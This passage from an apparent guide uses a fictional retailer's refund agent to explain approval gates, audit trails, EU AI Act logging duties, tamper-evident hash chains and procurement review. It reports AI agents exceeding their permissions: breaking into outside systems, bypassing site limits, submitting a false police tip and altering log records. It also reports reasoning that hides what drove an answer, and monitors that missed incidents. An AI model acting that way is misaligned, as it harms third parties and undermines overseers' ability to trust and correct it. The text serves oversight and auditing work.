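A better screen can also save more than it costs, even if it makes managers more suspicious. With the 75.8% catch rate and 14.2% false block rate of the consequence screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, reviewing every refund above $100 would prevent $2.43 in losses per refund and cost about $1.11. That estimate is optimistic for a shop where one refund in 200 is fraudulent, but the catch rate could fall a lot before the reviews cost more than they saved.

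The rule works for losses that the retailer can afford and that happen often enough to average out, but it can be wrong for rare disasters. Suppose one call in a million would upload the whole customer database, at a cost of $2 million. At a 13.6% catch rate, a manager's review would prevent an average loss of $0.27 per call and cost $0.50, so under the rule the retailer should skip it. Yet a single such upload could bankrupt the company. It would be more sensible for software to block the upload, which costs almost nothing and doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

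L should also include harm to other people. An employer's accounts won't show what a rejected applicant lost, so an approval gate in hiring may look like a waste of money even when it is worth having. Where the law requires human oversight, a company can't drop it just because it costs more than it saves.

The hardest number to get is q, but the retailer can measure it as Anthropic did, by planting fake fraudulent refund requests among the real ones and counting how many its managers stop. The payment software must block these refunds whatever the managers decide. The retailer should tell managers about the tests and promptly tell them when they miss one, because seeing a mistake may restore their attention. If they stop only 10 of 200 planted frauds, their catch rate is the 5% in the table, and the retailer should change the gate before blaming them.

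## What an audit trail must record

Two months after the retailer refunds the cracked table, an accountant notices the $640 and asks why the retailer paid it. The manager who approved the refund has forgotten the case, so the answer has to come from the audit trail. A good trail lets a person who wasn't there answer five questions:

- What did the agent do, and when?
- On whose authority did it act?
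- Which model, instructions and tools did it use?
- What data did it read?
- What was the result?

The retailer's software already keeps logs, but mostly for other purposes. A debugging log helps programmers find faults, so it might show that the refund tool ran for 0.9 seconds without an error. A security log helps staff spot intruders by recording logins, refused access and changes to permissions, so it would show that the agent's account logged in normally. Both logs would look the same if the agent had refunded the wrong order.

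*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a set of design patterns for agent software. A structured logger records when each function starts, finishes or fails. An action audit trail also records the parameters of each tool call, the model's decisions and the request that led to them. Yu's short code example is only a sketch, but a programmer who copied it would have a debugging log labelled as an audit trail. The example stores the time, the session, the function's name and the phase, but no parameters, so it couldn't distinguish a $64 refund from a $640 one.

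### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires every high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. Notes that staff type up afterwards would not be enough. The system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or has changed substantially since its assessment
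- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

Article 12 covers what the provider builds. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatic logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Each must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires.

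Six months may be too short for some systems. If the retailer's agent refuses someone an instalment plan in January and the retailer deletes its logs in July, the retailer can't explain the decision when the person challenges it in September. A lender would have trouble arguing that six months suits the purpose of a credit system. These duties start in December 2027 and don't cover the refund agent.

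The Act leaves the provider to work out which events and fields serve the three purposes, with one exception. Article 12(3) sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as stadium cameras used to find banned fans. The logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

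Treating the list in Article 12(3) as binding on every high-risk system is a common error. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a logging format for agents, makes this error in a compliance checklist. Most agents have no reference database in the Article's sense, so the checklist fills that entry with the agent's name, version and model.

The error could leave a company with too little in its logs. A lender that recorded only the four items would know when its credit system ran and who checked the results, but not which model version scored an applicant or how often its staff overruled the score. It would need those last two facts to monitor the system properly.

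### Unfinished standards

Providers would normally look to technical standards for the missing detail, but the main one, ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging, appears to have been still unpublished in early December. Voting on an earlier draft was due to end on 10 February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the text had reached the final draft stage, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists it as a final draft.

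*EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises the earlier draft, under which a system would log events during routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. For the refund agent, these events might be an order lookup, an alarm because refunds have doubled in an hour, and a manager's refusal.

According to VDE's summary, the information to log is mostly about errors. It includes error codes, severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. A fraudulent refund that is processed normally produces no error code, so a company that logged only these items would miss most of what an investigator needs. The draft doesn't require a fixed structure, but an annex provides a sample.

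The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 refers to the ISO/IEC text and is meant to become one of the AI Act's harmonised standards. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* shows that the draft went out for national comment on 28 May 2026, with publication forecast for 30 May 2027. If that schedule holds, providers will have about six months between publication and the start of the first duties.

Sharif's format is written for agents and goes into much more detail, but it is an Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and drafts lapse after six months unless renewed. Sharif's draft, dated 19 August 2026, still gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, although the EU had postponed them in July. It also misdescribes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes.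 A company should check the draft's legal claims before relying on them.

In this format, when an agent in a high-risk system moves money, the software records the authorisation decision before the action and the result in a separate record afterwards. A single record written after the payment can't prove that anyone checked the payment beforehand.

The draft's treatment of parameters is less convincing. To protect privacy, Sharif forbids storing them in the trail and keeps only a fingerprint of them, like the one the retailer's gate uses to detect a changed call. In the draft's example of a £500 transfer, the record puts the amount in a field meant for an action's estimated cost and omits the recipient. An auditor would need the original data, which Sharif allows a company to keep in a separate system.

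The fingerprint also doesn't reliably hide the refund amount. Someone who knew the order number, the card and how the software formats a refund call could compute the fingerprint for every amount up to $1,000 and see which one matches. A computer can try all 100,000 amounts almost instantly. The retailer would do better to store the actual parameters and restrict who can read them.

### A complete record of the $640 refund

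Neither the Act nor the unfinished standards give the retailer a ready-made list of fields, so it has to write its own. This invented record covers the refund for the cracked table:

| Field | Entry | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Record and task | Record 7, task T-118 | Which other records belong to this complaint |
| Times on 1 December 2026 | Requested 10:02:11, approved 10:41:37, paid 10:41:39 | Whether the approval came before the payment |
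| Requester | Customer 2093, logged in, message 5512 | Whether the person who complained had placed the order |
| Agent and account | Refund agent, using its own account | Whether the agent or an employee made the call |
| Model | The supplier's name and the exact version | Whether a run of bad refunds began with a new version |
| Instructions | Version 14, with a saved copy | Whether the agent ignored its instructions or followed bad ones |
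| Tools | Order lookup, refund and reply, with their limits | What else the agent could have done |
| Data read | Message 5512, its photo, and the item, price and payment method for order 118 | Whether a fake note or a wrong price misled the agent |
| Exact call | Refund order 118, $640.00, to the card ending 4417 | What the agent asked the payment software to do |
| Rule applied | Refund policy version 6: above $100, ask a manager | Whether the gate followed the policy in force that day |
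| Approver | Manager 207, own login, may approve up to $1,000 | Whether this person had the authority to approve it |
| Approver's screen | Saved copy showing the call, the price, the paying card, the photo and no earlier refunds | Whether the manager had the facts needed to judge it |
| Decision | Approved unchanged after 50 seconds: "crack across the top" | Whether the manager agreed, and why |
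| Approval number and fingerprint | A-3391, matches the call | Whether the retailer paid the same call that the manager approved |
| Result | $640.00 paid once, payment reference 90177 | Whether the customer received the money |

The gate would add to this record when it holds the call, when the manager decides, and when the payment software replies. If the system crashed partway through, an investigator could see how far the refund had got.

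The retailer needs to save copies of anything that may change. Once somebody edits the refund instructions, an entry reading "current refund instructions" no longer identifies the version the agent used. The order page that the agent read in December may also show a different price by February. The copy of the approver's screen also protects the manager, because it can show that a mistake came from the design of the approval gate.

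*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) points out that checking a rule against a record can have three outcomes: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or nobody can tell. The paper proves that nobody can ever tell if the rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contain. For example, to check that a manager approved every refund above $100 before payment, the retailer needs the amount, the approver's authority and the times of approval and payment. If its software never stores the approval time, it can't check the rule for any of these refunds, however many it logs.

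When the agent rejects a complaint, it makes no refund call, so the retailer should keep the customer's message, the data the agent read, its decision and its reply.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for developers to record the agent's reasoning as well, including how it broke down the task, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions. Like the reasoning on an approver's screen, these notes are only the model's own account, so the retailer should keep them separate from facts taken from its order and payment systems.

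This detail makes the audit trail a store of sensitive data. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests redaction, retention limits or summaries for sensitive content. The retailer can record only the last four digits of a card number and still answer every question in the table. Blurring the customer's photo would prevent anyone from checking the manager's judgement later, so the retailer should restrict access to the photo and delete it on a fixed date.

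### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose the retailer adds a second agent that assesses photos of damage. The refund agent sends it the photo of the table, the photo agent reports that the table is beyond repair, and the refund agent requests $640. If the photo showed someone else's table, the refund record alone would suggest that the refund agent made the mistake.

Identifiers connect the two agents' work. Each record has its own number, the number of the task and the number of the record that led to it, called its parent:

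| Record | Task | Parent | Agent | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | T-118 | 3 | Refund agent | Asks the photo agent to assess the photo |
| 5 | T-118 | 4 | Photo agent | Opens the photo |
| 6 | T-118 | 5 | Photo agent | Reports that the table is beyond repair |
| 7 | T-118 | 6 | Refund agent | Requests the $640 refund |

An investigator who starts at record 7 can follow the parent numbers back through the photo agent's report to the customer's message. The investigator can also use the task number to find these records in a log that mixes hundreds of complaints. *Agent-Native Applications* calls the result a decision path, which may link the prompts, retrieved information, tool calls, policy decisions and delegations behind an action.

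Sharif's draft handles this link less well. When an agent splits its work into parallel paths, each path gets a separate session, and the delegation record in the original session must refer to the new one. But the draft lists no field for that reference in the delegation record, so two companies could store it differently. The first record of the new session must have no parent, so someone tracing a bad action in that session would have to search other sessions to find out who had asked for it. Recording the link in both sessions avoids this.

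The trail must record who authorised each action as well as the order of the actions. If the photo agent worked through the refund agent's login, its actions would appear under the wrong name. The Singapore Consensus describes a shift towards "on-behalf-of" delegation, in which an agent proves both its own identity and what it may do for someone else. The photo agent's records would then name the photo agent, the refund agent that gave it the work, and the customer whose complaint started the task. They should also state the limits of the delegation, such as that the photo agent may open this photo but may not issue refunds.

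Under the Singapore Consensus's auditability principle, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during its work and afterwards. The principle divides the work among several parties:

- The agent's developer builds the logging, and a way for users to inspect what the agent did for them.
- The deployer adapts the logging to its own use, protects the logs and sets up alerts.
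- When several agents work together, whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that distributes work among them, keeps the trail coherent.

The retailer is responsible for the last job if it runs both agents on its own software. If it rents a platform that coordinates them, the vendor may be responsible, and the retailer should find out before it needs the records.

The principle is harder to apply when no single company coordinates the agents. Suppose the refund agent asks the table manufacturer's warranty agent to reimburse the $640. Each company can log its own side, but an investigator may have no way to match the two sets of records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a broken attribution chain. It proposes a shared audit system in which each company contributes and signs its part of the log, and a common identity scheme links the parts. Nian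 and colleagues still list as an open problem how several parties can reach a joint verdict when none of them holds the complete record. Until there is an accepted solution, the retailer and the manufacturer can at least store each other's task numbers.

### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues offer a broader test of whether a trail is good enough. In their framework, a defensible audit ends in a verdict with five parts:

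V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c its context, ν whether it complied with a stated policy, r who or what was responsible, and σ the protection of the evidence. Each part depends on a different property of the system:

| Dimension | The auditor's question | How the refund trail could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It mentions a refund but not the amount or the card |
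| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It leaves out an earlier attempt that the gate blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It has no approval time |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the refund agent but not the photo agent |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Someone could edit it without leaving a trace |

Lifecycle coverage, which includes recording blocked requests, is easy to overlook. Suppose a fraudster's message led the agent to request a refund to a new card, the gate blocked it, and the agent then requested the same refund to the original card. The second request looks routine by itself. Together with the first, it suggests that somebody has tampered with the agent's instructions, and the retailer should examine the message before paying the refund.

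Each dimension has two measures, one for whether the evidence exists and one for whether it is good enough to use, because a log can include every event without enough detail to explain any of them. For action recoverability, the two measures are action coverage and record fidelity. Suppose a complaint involves five relevant actions: the lookup, the refund request, the approval, the payment and the reply. If the log contains four of them, action coverage is 80%. If it keeps three of the six fields needed to reconstruct each of those four, record fidelity is 50%. An organisation sets its own thresholds for most of the measures, and Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on where to set them.

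The framework covers only rules that software can check mechanically, such as "a refund above $100 needs prior approval". It excludes a rule against revealing anything that could identify a customer, because checking that rule would require the software to interpret what the agent wrote. The integrity of evidence ranges from records that anyone can alter to records that are digitally signed. The Singapore Consensus includes tamper-evidence in a baseline that regulators are converging on, but Article 12 does not require it.

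Nian and colleagues support their argument with measurements from three tools of their own. A security scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 findings, 269 of them rated critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. The researchers reason that a system with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan doesn't measure auditability directly, and a project could have careless input checks and an excellent log. The count is also uncertain, since only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When a later version of the scanner examined the AI assistant OpenClaw, it classified 615 of its own 680 findings as likely false positives.

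The evidence that good records add little delay is stronger. The second tool intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and stores the full parameters, output, time and decision in a signed record. Over 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of them. A language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond, so users wouldn't notice the delay. The tool also stopped all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, though with so few attacks the true miss rate for similar ones could still be about 6%. It recorded which agent made each call, but only part of the chain of delegation behind it.

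The third tool hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can work out which agent wrote what when the records are missing. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, it scored 21% to 25% for naming the right agent, while other methods scored 4% or less. Guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, but the other methods' low scores suggest that guessing would score lower on this measure. Even when the method works, it recovers only authorship, not the missing parameters or approvals.

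All three sets of results come from open-source projects or controlled tests, and Nian and colleagues have not yet fully audited a deployed agent.

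## Whether logs are complete, trustworthy and read

The accountant who asks about the $640 refund has to rely on the retailer's log. If anyone with access to the database can change $640 to $64 without leaving a trace, the log is weak evidence of the amount refunded. Engineers can make a log tamper-evident, which means that somebody who checks it later can detect a change, but a person with enough access can always alter or delete the file.

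### Chaining the records

Tamper evidence usually relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a fixed-length fingerprint called a hash. The retailer's gate uses this kind of fingerprint to match a payment with its approval. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same hash under SHA-256, a widely used hash function.

Storing a hash next to each record wouldn't help much, because a forger could change the record and replace its hash. A hash chain makes this harder by feeding each hash into the next one:

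h(i) = H(h(i−1) followed by record i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash stored with record i, and h(i−1) is the hash stored with the previous record. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record.

SHA-256 is too laborious to work out by hand, but a toy function shows how the chain behaves. Multiply the previous hash by 31, add the refund in dollars, and keep the last three digits, starting from 0. The log contains refunds of $25, $640 and $40, and a forger changes the $640 to $64:

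| Record | Original refund | Stored hash | Refund after the change | Correct hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | 0 × 31 + 25 = 25, so 025 | $25 | 025 |
| 2 | $640 | 25 × 31 + 640 = 1,415, so 415 | $64 | 25 × 31 + 64 = 839, so 839 |
| 3 | $40 | 415 × 31 + 40 = 12,905, so 905 | $40 | 839 × 31 + 40 = 26,049, so 049 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 839 for record 2, but the log contains 415. If the forger replaces 415 with 839, record 3's stored hash of 905 is wrong, because it should now be 049. To hide the change, the forger has to replace every later hash too.

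The toy function would be useless in practice because the forger, after changing record 2, could change the refund in record 3 to $896 and make the chain end in 905 again. With a real cryptographic hash function, nobody should be able to find such a substitute.

### What a valid chain can hide

A forger who can rewrite the whole log doesn't need a substitute, because they can store the hashes 025, 839 and 049 to make the chain valid again. Digital signatures on the hashes stop a forger who lacks the signing key, but not an administrator who holds it.

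Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If someone deletes record 3, the remaining hashes, 025 and 415, form a valid chain of two records. The chain also can't reveal a refund that was never logged. If the agent paid out another $300 without recording it, all three hashes would still match.

A checkpoint held by another party reveals when earlier records have been rewritten or cut. Suppose the retailer sends its latest hash every hour to an outside auditor, who keeps it. If the auditor holds 905 for record 3, neither the rewritten chain nor the shortened one will match. The auditor needs only the hash, not customer data. An insider can still rewrite anything logged since the last checkpoint, so the retailer might send an extra one after each large refund. But a checkpoint can't expose the unlogged $300, or a record that was already false when the software wrote it.

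Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Hearsay* that a log's hash chain can be valid even when its records are false. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness. A harness is the software that runs a model, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. They then made aider write false records as it worked. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never written. The chain was valid in all 28 runs.

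Logs can also have gaps when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with one model. The rejected calls did no damage because the harness never ran them, but an investigator would want to know if an agent had tried to do something harmful.

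Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. An AI model made these judgements from the source code, so individual judgements could be wrong, but a model from another company also found no such record.

### Comparing the log with an outside record

The retailer already has an independent record of its refunds, the statement from its payment processor. The agent can't write to that statement, so the retailer can compare it with the agent's log every day:

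| Agent's log | Processor's statement | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| $640, order 118 | $640, order 118 | The records agree |
| Nothing | $300, order 122 | The agent paid without logging it, the log lost a record, or somebody else used the account |
| $40, order 125 | Nothing | The payment failed, or the log is false |
| $64, order 131 | $640, order 131 | Somebody altered the log, or the software recorded the wrong amount |

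The employee has to check the statement against the log as well as the log against the statement, because looking up only the logged refunds would miss the $300. The agent also needs its own account with the processor, because otherwise the $300 could be a refund that a colleague made over the phone.

Other actions have to be checked against different outside records. The mail server can show which emails the agent sent, and the order database can keep its own list of the records the agent opened. Wrongly refused complaints never reach the payment processor, but the retailer can count the messages in its customer inbox and check that the log contains a decision for each one.

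Dai and colleagues built a general version of this comparison. They placed one recorder between the harness and the model to copy every message, and another on the agent's computer to note each program that started and each file that changed. This outside record exposed all 28 false logs that the hash chain had passed. In a stricter test, the researchers fixed their comparison rules before any runs, then detected 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones.

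People and AI models did much worse when they had only the log to read. On a different set of 115 altered records, the best AI model noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the clean records. Human readers, deciding by majority vote in groups of three, noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10%. The alterations were small and careful, so cruder ones would be easier to spot.

The comparison also has weaknesses. The tests covered only coding tasks lasting up to seven minutes. An AI attacker that had studied the rules got 35 invented entries past the check by reusing genuine sentences from the log, until the researchers fixed the flaw. A company that runs its own outside recorder can also falsify the recorder's records. To test for this, the researchers obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from one set of runs, and these matched the recorder's copies exactly.

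### Before a company claims its logs are complete

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an auditor would have to check vendors' advertised claims that their logs are complete and tamper-proof. The auditor first verifies the signatures and the chain, using keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, and then tests for completeness by comparing the log with a record that the agent doesn't write.

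Even if the log passes, the auditor can't confirm that it is tamper-proof or that nothing happened beyond the actions the independent record covers. The retailer could reasonably claim that its log is tamper-evident up to the last checkpoint and complete for card refunds, but it should not call the log tamper-proof in its brochure.

Zhao and colleagues also require anyone who makes a claim about an agent to settle four things before an auditor reads any records:

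- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records needed, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "A manager approves every large refund" would fail this test. The retailer could instead claim that every refund above $100 that its agent issued in December 2026 complied with version 6 of the refund policy. The auditor would need the agent's log, the approval log and the payment processor's statement, and could conclude that the records support the claim, contradict it or are not enough to decide.

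The agent's own log can never support such a claim. Suppose the agent issued three large refunds in December, all approved. If it had also issued an unapproved $300 refund and not logged it, its log would be identical, including any signatures. An auditor who reads only that log therefore has to reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent issued the extra refund, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the auditor can only answer that the claim is undecidable.

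One large refund by the agent is enough to disprove the claim if it appears on the processor's statement and has no matching entry in a complete approval log. But if the retailer has lost an hour of the log, a manager may have approved the refund during that hour. The auditor should then say that they cannot determine whether the refund was approved, and report the lost records as a separate failure.

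The proof assumes that the outside record is accurate and that the audited company can't alter it. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with invented records and haven't tested it in a real audit. Applying the method to everything an agent does would be a lot of work for a small company, but for refunds the main outside record is a statement that the retailer receives anyway.

### A system that can prove individual records

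Anthropic's case studies include an agent that altered records and one that mislabelled a transcript, so agents should not have write access to the log. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that enforces this for agents on a personal computer. The agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks the agent's permissions, holds the action for human approval if the rules require it, and writes the log itself.

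PunkGo uses a Merkle tree instead of a simple chain. It hashes every record, then hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. To prove that a record is in the log, PunkGo supplies the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The person checking combines these with the record's own hash, one level at a time, and should arrive at the root.

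These proofs are short because each level halves the number of hashes. A log of 10,000 records needs 14 levels, since 13 would cover only 8,192. A proof contains one 32-byte hash per level, so it takes 448 bytes, the size that Zhang reports. With a simple chain, the person checking a record would need all the later ones to recompute every hash through to the end of the log. A Merkle tree would therefore let the retailer prove one customer's refund without showing anybody else's.

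The median action took less than 1.3 milliseconds in Zhang's tests, and PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second. If an agent made 2,000 calls a day, PunkGo could process them all in about five seconds, so speed is a poor reason to leave a log unprotected.

PunkGo protects the log from the agent but not from the computer's administrator, who can stop the program, edit the stored records and rebuild the tree. Sending the tree's root to another party would expose such changes. Zhang designed PunkGo so that it can export roots, but it doesn't yet compare them with outside copies.

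### The model's reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before requesting a tool call, and this text can save an investigator a lot of time. If the refund agent wrote "the note from head office overrides the refund limit", the investigator would know to look for a forged note.

Investigators of recent incidents have relied on such records. In a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking skills, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) re-examined the transcripts to find out why. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR could use records to reconstruct, in broad terms, how the agents had worked together and what their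 goals seemed to be.

A model's written reasoning does not prove why it acted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may mention hints more often, but the experiment shows that a model's explanation can leave out what changed its answer.

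Readers also tend to trust an agent's account too much. Dai and colleagues inserted an invented sentence into 14 runs and asked an AI reader what had happened. Every time, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report. The three AI readers also overestimated the share of their evidence that rested on more than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

The retailer should therefore treat the agent's written reasoning as it would a statement from an employee under investigation. It can check the approval log if the agent wrote that a manager had approved the refund, but no log can show whether the agent refunded the table out of sympathy, as it claimed.

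### Full logs and privacy

A complete log of the refund agent contains everything customers told it, which might include a customer's explanation that she reported the damage late because she was in hospital. It may also contain passwords or access keys the agent used in its tool calls, which makes the log attractive to thieves. The GDPR requires a company to collect no more personal data than it needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. Investigators, however, would prefer to keep everything, since they can't predict what they will need.

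Tamper evidence makes it harder to delete personal data. If a customer asks the retailer to delete her data and it removes her record, the chain breaks, as it would if somebody had tampered with it. The usual solution is to store her message and photo separately and put only their hashes in the chain, so that the retailer can delete the originals without breaking it. Somebody could still recover a short item, such as a refund amount, by hashing guesses until one matches. To prevent this, the retailer should add a long random number to each item before hashing it, and delete the number when it deletes the item.

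Another method is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the data is due for deletion, which also makes backup copies unreadable. The retailer can usually keep the amount, the date and the approval, because the GDPR's right to deletion has exceptions for records that the law requires and for data needed in legal claims.

Secrets such as passwords and keys need different treatment, because an investigator needs to know which account the agent used, not its password. The logging software should remove them before it writes the record. Removing them afterwards is too late, because copies may already have reached backups and people who read the logs.

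Companies also limit who can read the full log. The person who reviews refunds each day might see only order numbers and amounts, while an investigator who states a reason could open the messages, with that access recorded. If an outside AI model reviews the log, its supplier also receives personal data. Companies can also set different retention periods for different fields, such as deleting photos well before payment records.

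Each of these compromises loses some evidence, and so does choosing a model supplier that deletes messages quickly, which the release review favoured. In Dai and colleagues' test, the provider's stored copies were the only check on a dishonest operator. For refunds, the processor's statement is a better check and contains less personal data, so the retailer should still choose quick deletion. If an agent's actions leave no outside trace, it may be worth having the supplier keep its copies a little longer.

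### Logs that nobody reads

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips from the public. The model filled in and submitted a form there as though it might know something about a real unsolved murder.

The police learned of this on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the website's records, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. In a statement, the department said that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers", and called on technology companies to prevent their systems from sending false information to the police. *Police Furious After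 an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police also complained that they had not heard about it for months.

Anthropic gave its own account on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four types of behaviour by its models:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
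- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. The company says it is changing its training to make this less likely. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

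Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. That seems right for the murder tip, though the website's spam filter limited the impact, rather than any control at Anthropic. Outsiders can't judge the impact of most of the other cases because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Anthropic could later give the date, the model and the task, so it evidently had the records. The 81 days include both the time before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip and the time the company then took to tell the police. Reading logs sooner shortens only the first period. The second depends on whether the company has decided in advance whom to notify and how quickly, and a buyer can write those requirements into a contract.

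Another Anthropic investigation shows that a search of the logs can miss an incident. A configuration error left some cybersecurity tests connected to the internet when they should have been sealed off, and Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

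Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person would need about 77 working years to review 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each, so automated review is the only realistic way to search logs on this scale. But no reviewer could have found the January incident in transcripts that were not part of the search.

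Anthropic has since started doing part of this review before a tool call runs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for models that try to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. A check for unexpected access would probably have missed the murder tip, though, because that model was supposed to use real web pages.

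The retailer's logs are small enough for one employee to review with help from software. The daily comparison with the payment processor should come first, because it can find both missing records and wrong payments. Software can also alert the employee when refunds jump, when the gate blocks a request, or when the agent tries a different route after an error. A weekly random sample should include refused complaints, which are unlikely to trigger these alerts.

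The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more money the retailer can lose. If a new model version makes the agent overpay by $200 a day, a daily check limits the loss to about $200, but the loss reaches about $12,000 if an accountant notices only after two months. The retailer can measure its own delay by planting a harmless fake discrepancy in the log, such as a refund with no matching payment, and timing how long it takes someone to report it.

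## How software procurement review works and where AI departs from it

Procurement review is the set of security, privacy, legal and compliance checks that a buyer makes before signing a software contract. The furniture retailer was doing these checks long before it considered an agent. Using the same review for AI products is an obvious choice because the forms, the reviewers and the authority to refuse a purchase already exist.

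### An ordinary purchase

Suppose the retailer wants to buy help-desk software, which its staff would use to read and answer customers' messages. The employee requesting it fills in an intake form stating what the software does, what data it will hold, which systems it will connect to and what it costs.

The security team then assigns the vendor to a risk tier. It usually considers how sensitive the data is and how badly the business would suffer if the vendor failed. The retailer's tiers might look like this:

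| Tier | Example | Data | If the vendor fails | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Help-desk software | Customers' names, addresses and complaints | Staff can't answer customers | Every step below |
| Medium | Survey tool | Email addresses | The retailer loses a survey | Questionnaire and attestation report |
| Low | Program for drawing showroom layouts | None about people | Somebody draws on paper | Intake form only |

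Tiers keep the work manageable. If the retailer has 200 vendors and a full review takes 15 hours, fully reviewing them all would take 3,000 hours a year. If only 20 need a full review and 60 need a four-hour one, the total falls to 540 hours.

A high-tier vendor fills in a security questionnaire on topics such as encryption, backups and staff access. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, publishes a common one for cloud services. A listing in its public registry, *Conversational AI* (2025), describes the format as questions answered yes, no or not applicable, with space to justify each answer.

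Vendors describe themselves in the questionnaire, so the reviewer also asks for outside evidence. An attestation report, such as a SOC 2 report, gives an independent auditor's opinion on the vendor's controls, which are routines that prevent or detect problems. Closing a departing employee's account within a day is one example. The vendor may also supply a summary of a penetration test, in which it pays specialists to try to break in. The summary usually gives the number and severity of the flaws they found, without details that would help an attacker. The reviewer checks when the test was done, which systems it covered and whether anyone confirmed that the flaws were fixed.

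Meanwhile, lawyers negotiate a data processing agreement, which the GDPR requires when a vendor handles personal data on the buyer's behalf. The vendor agrees to use the data only as the buyer instructs, protect it, get permission before adding subcontractors, and delete or return it when the service ends.

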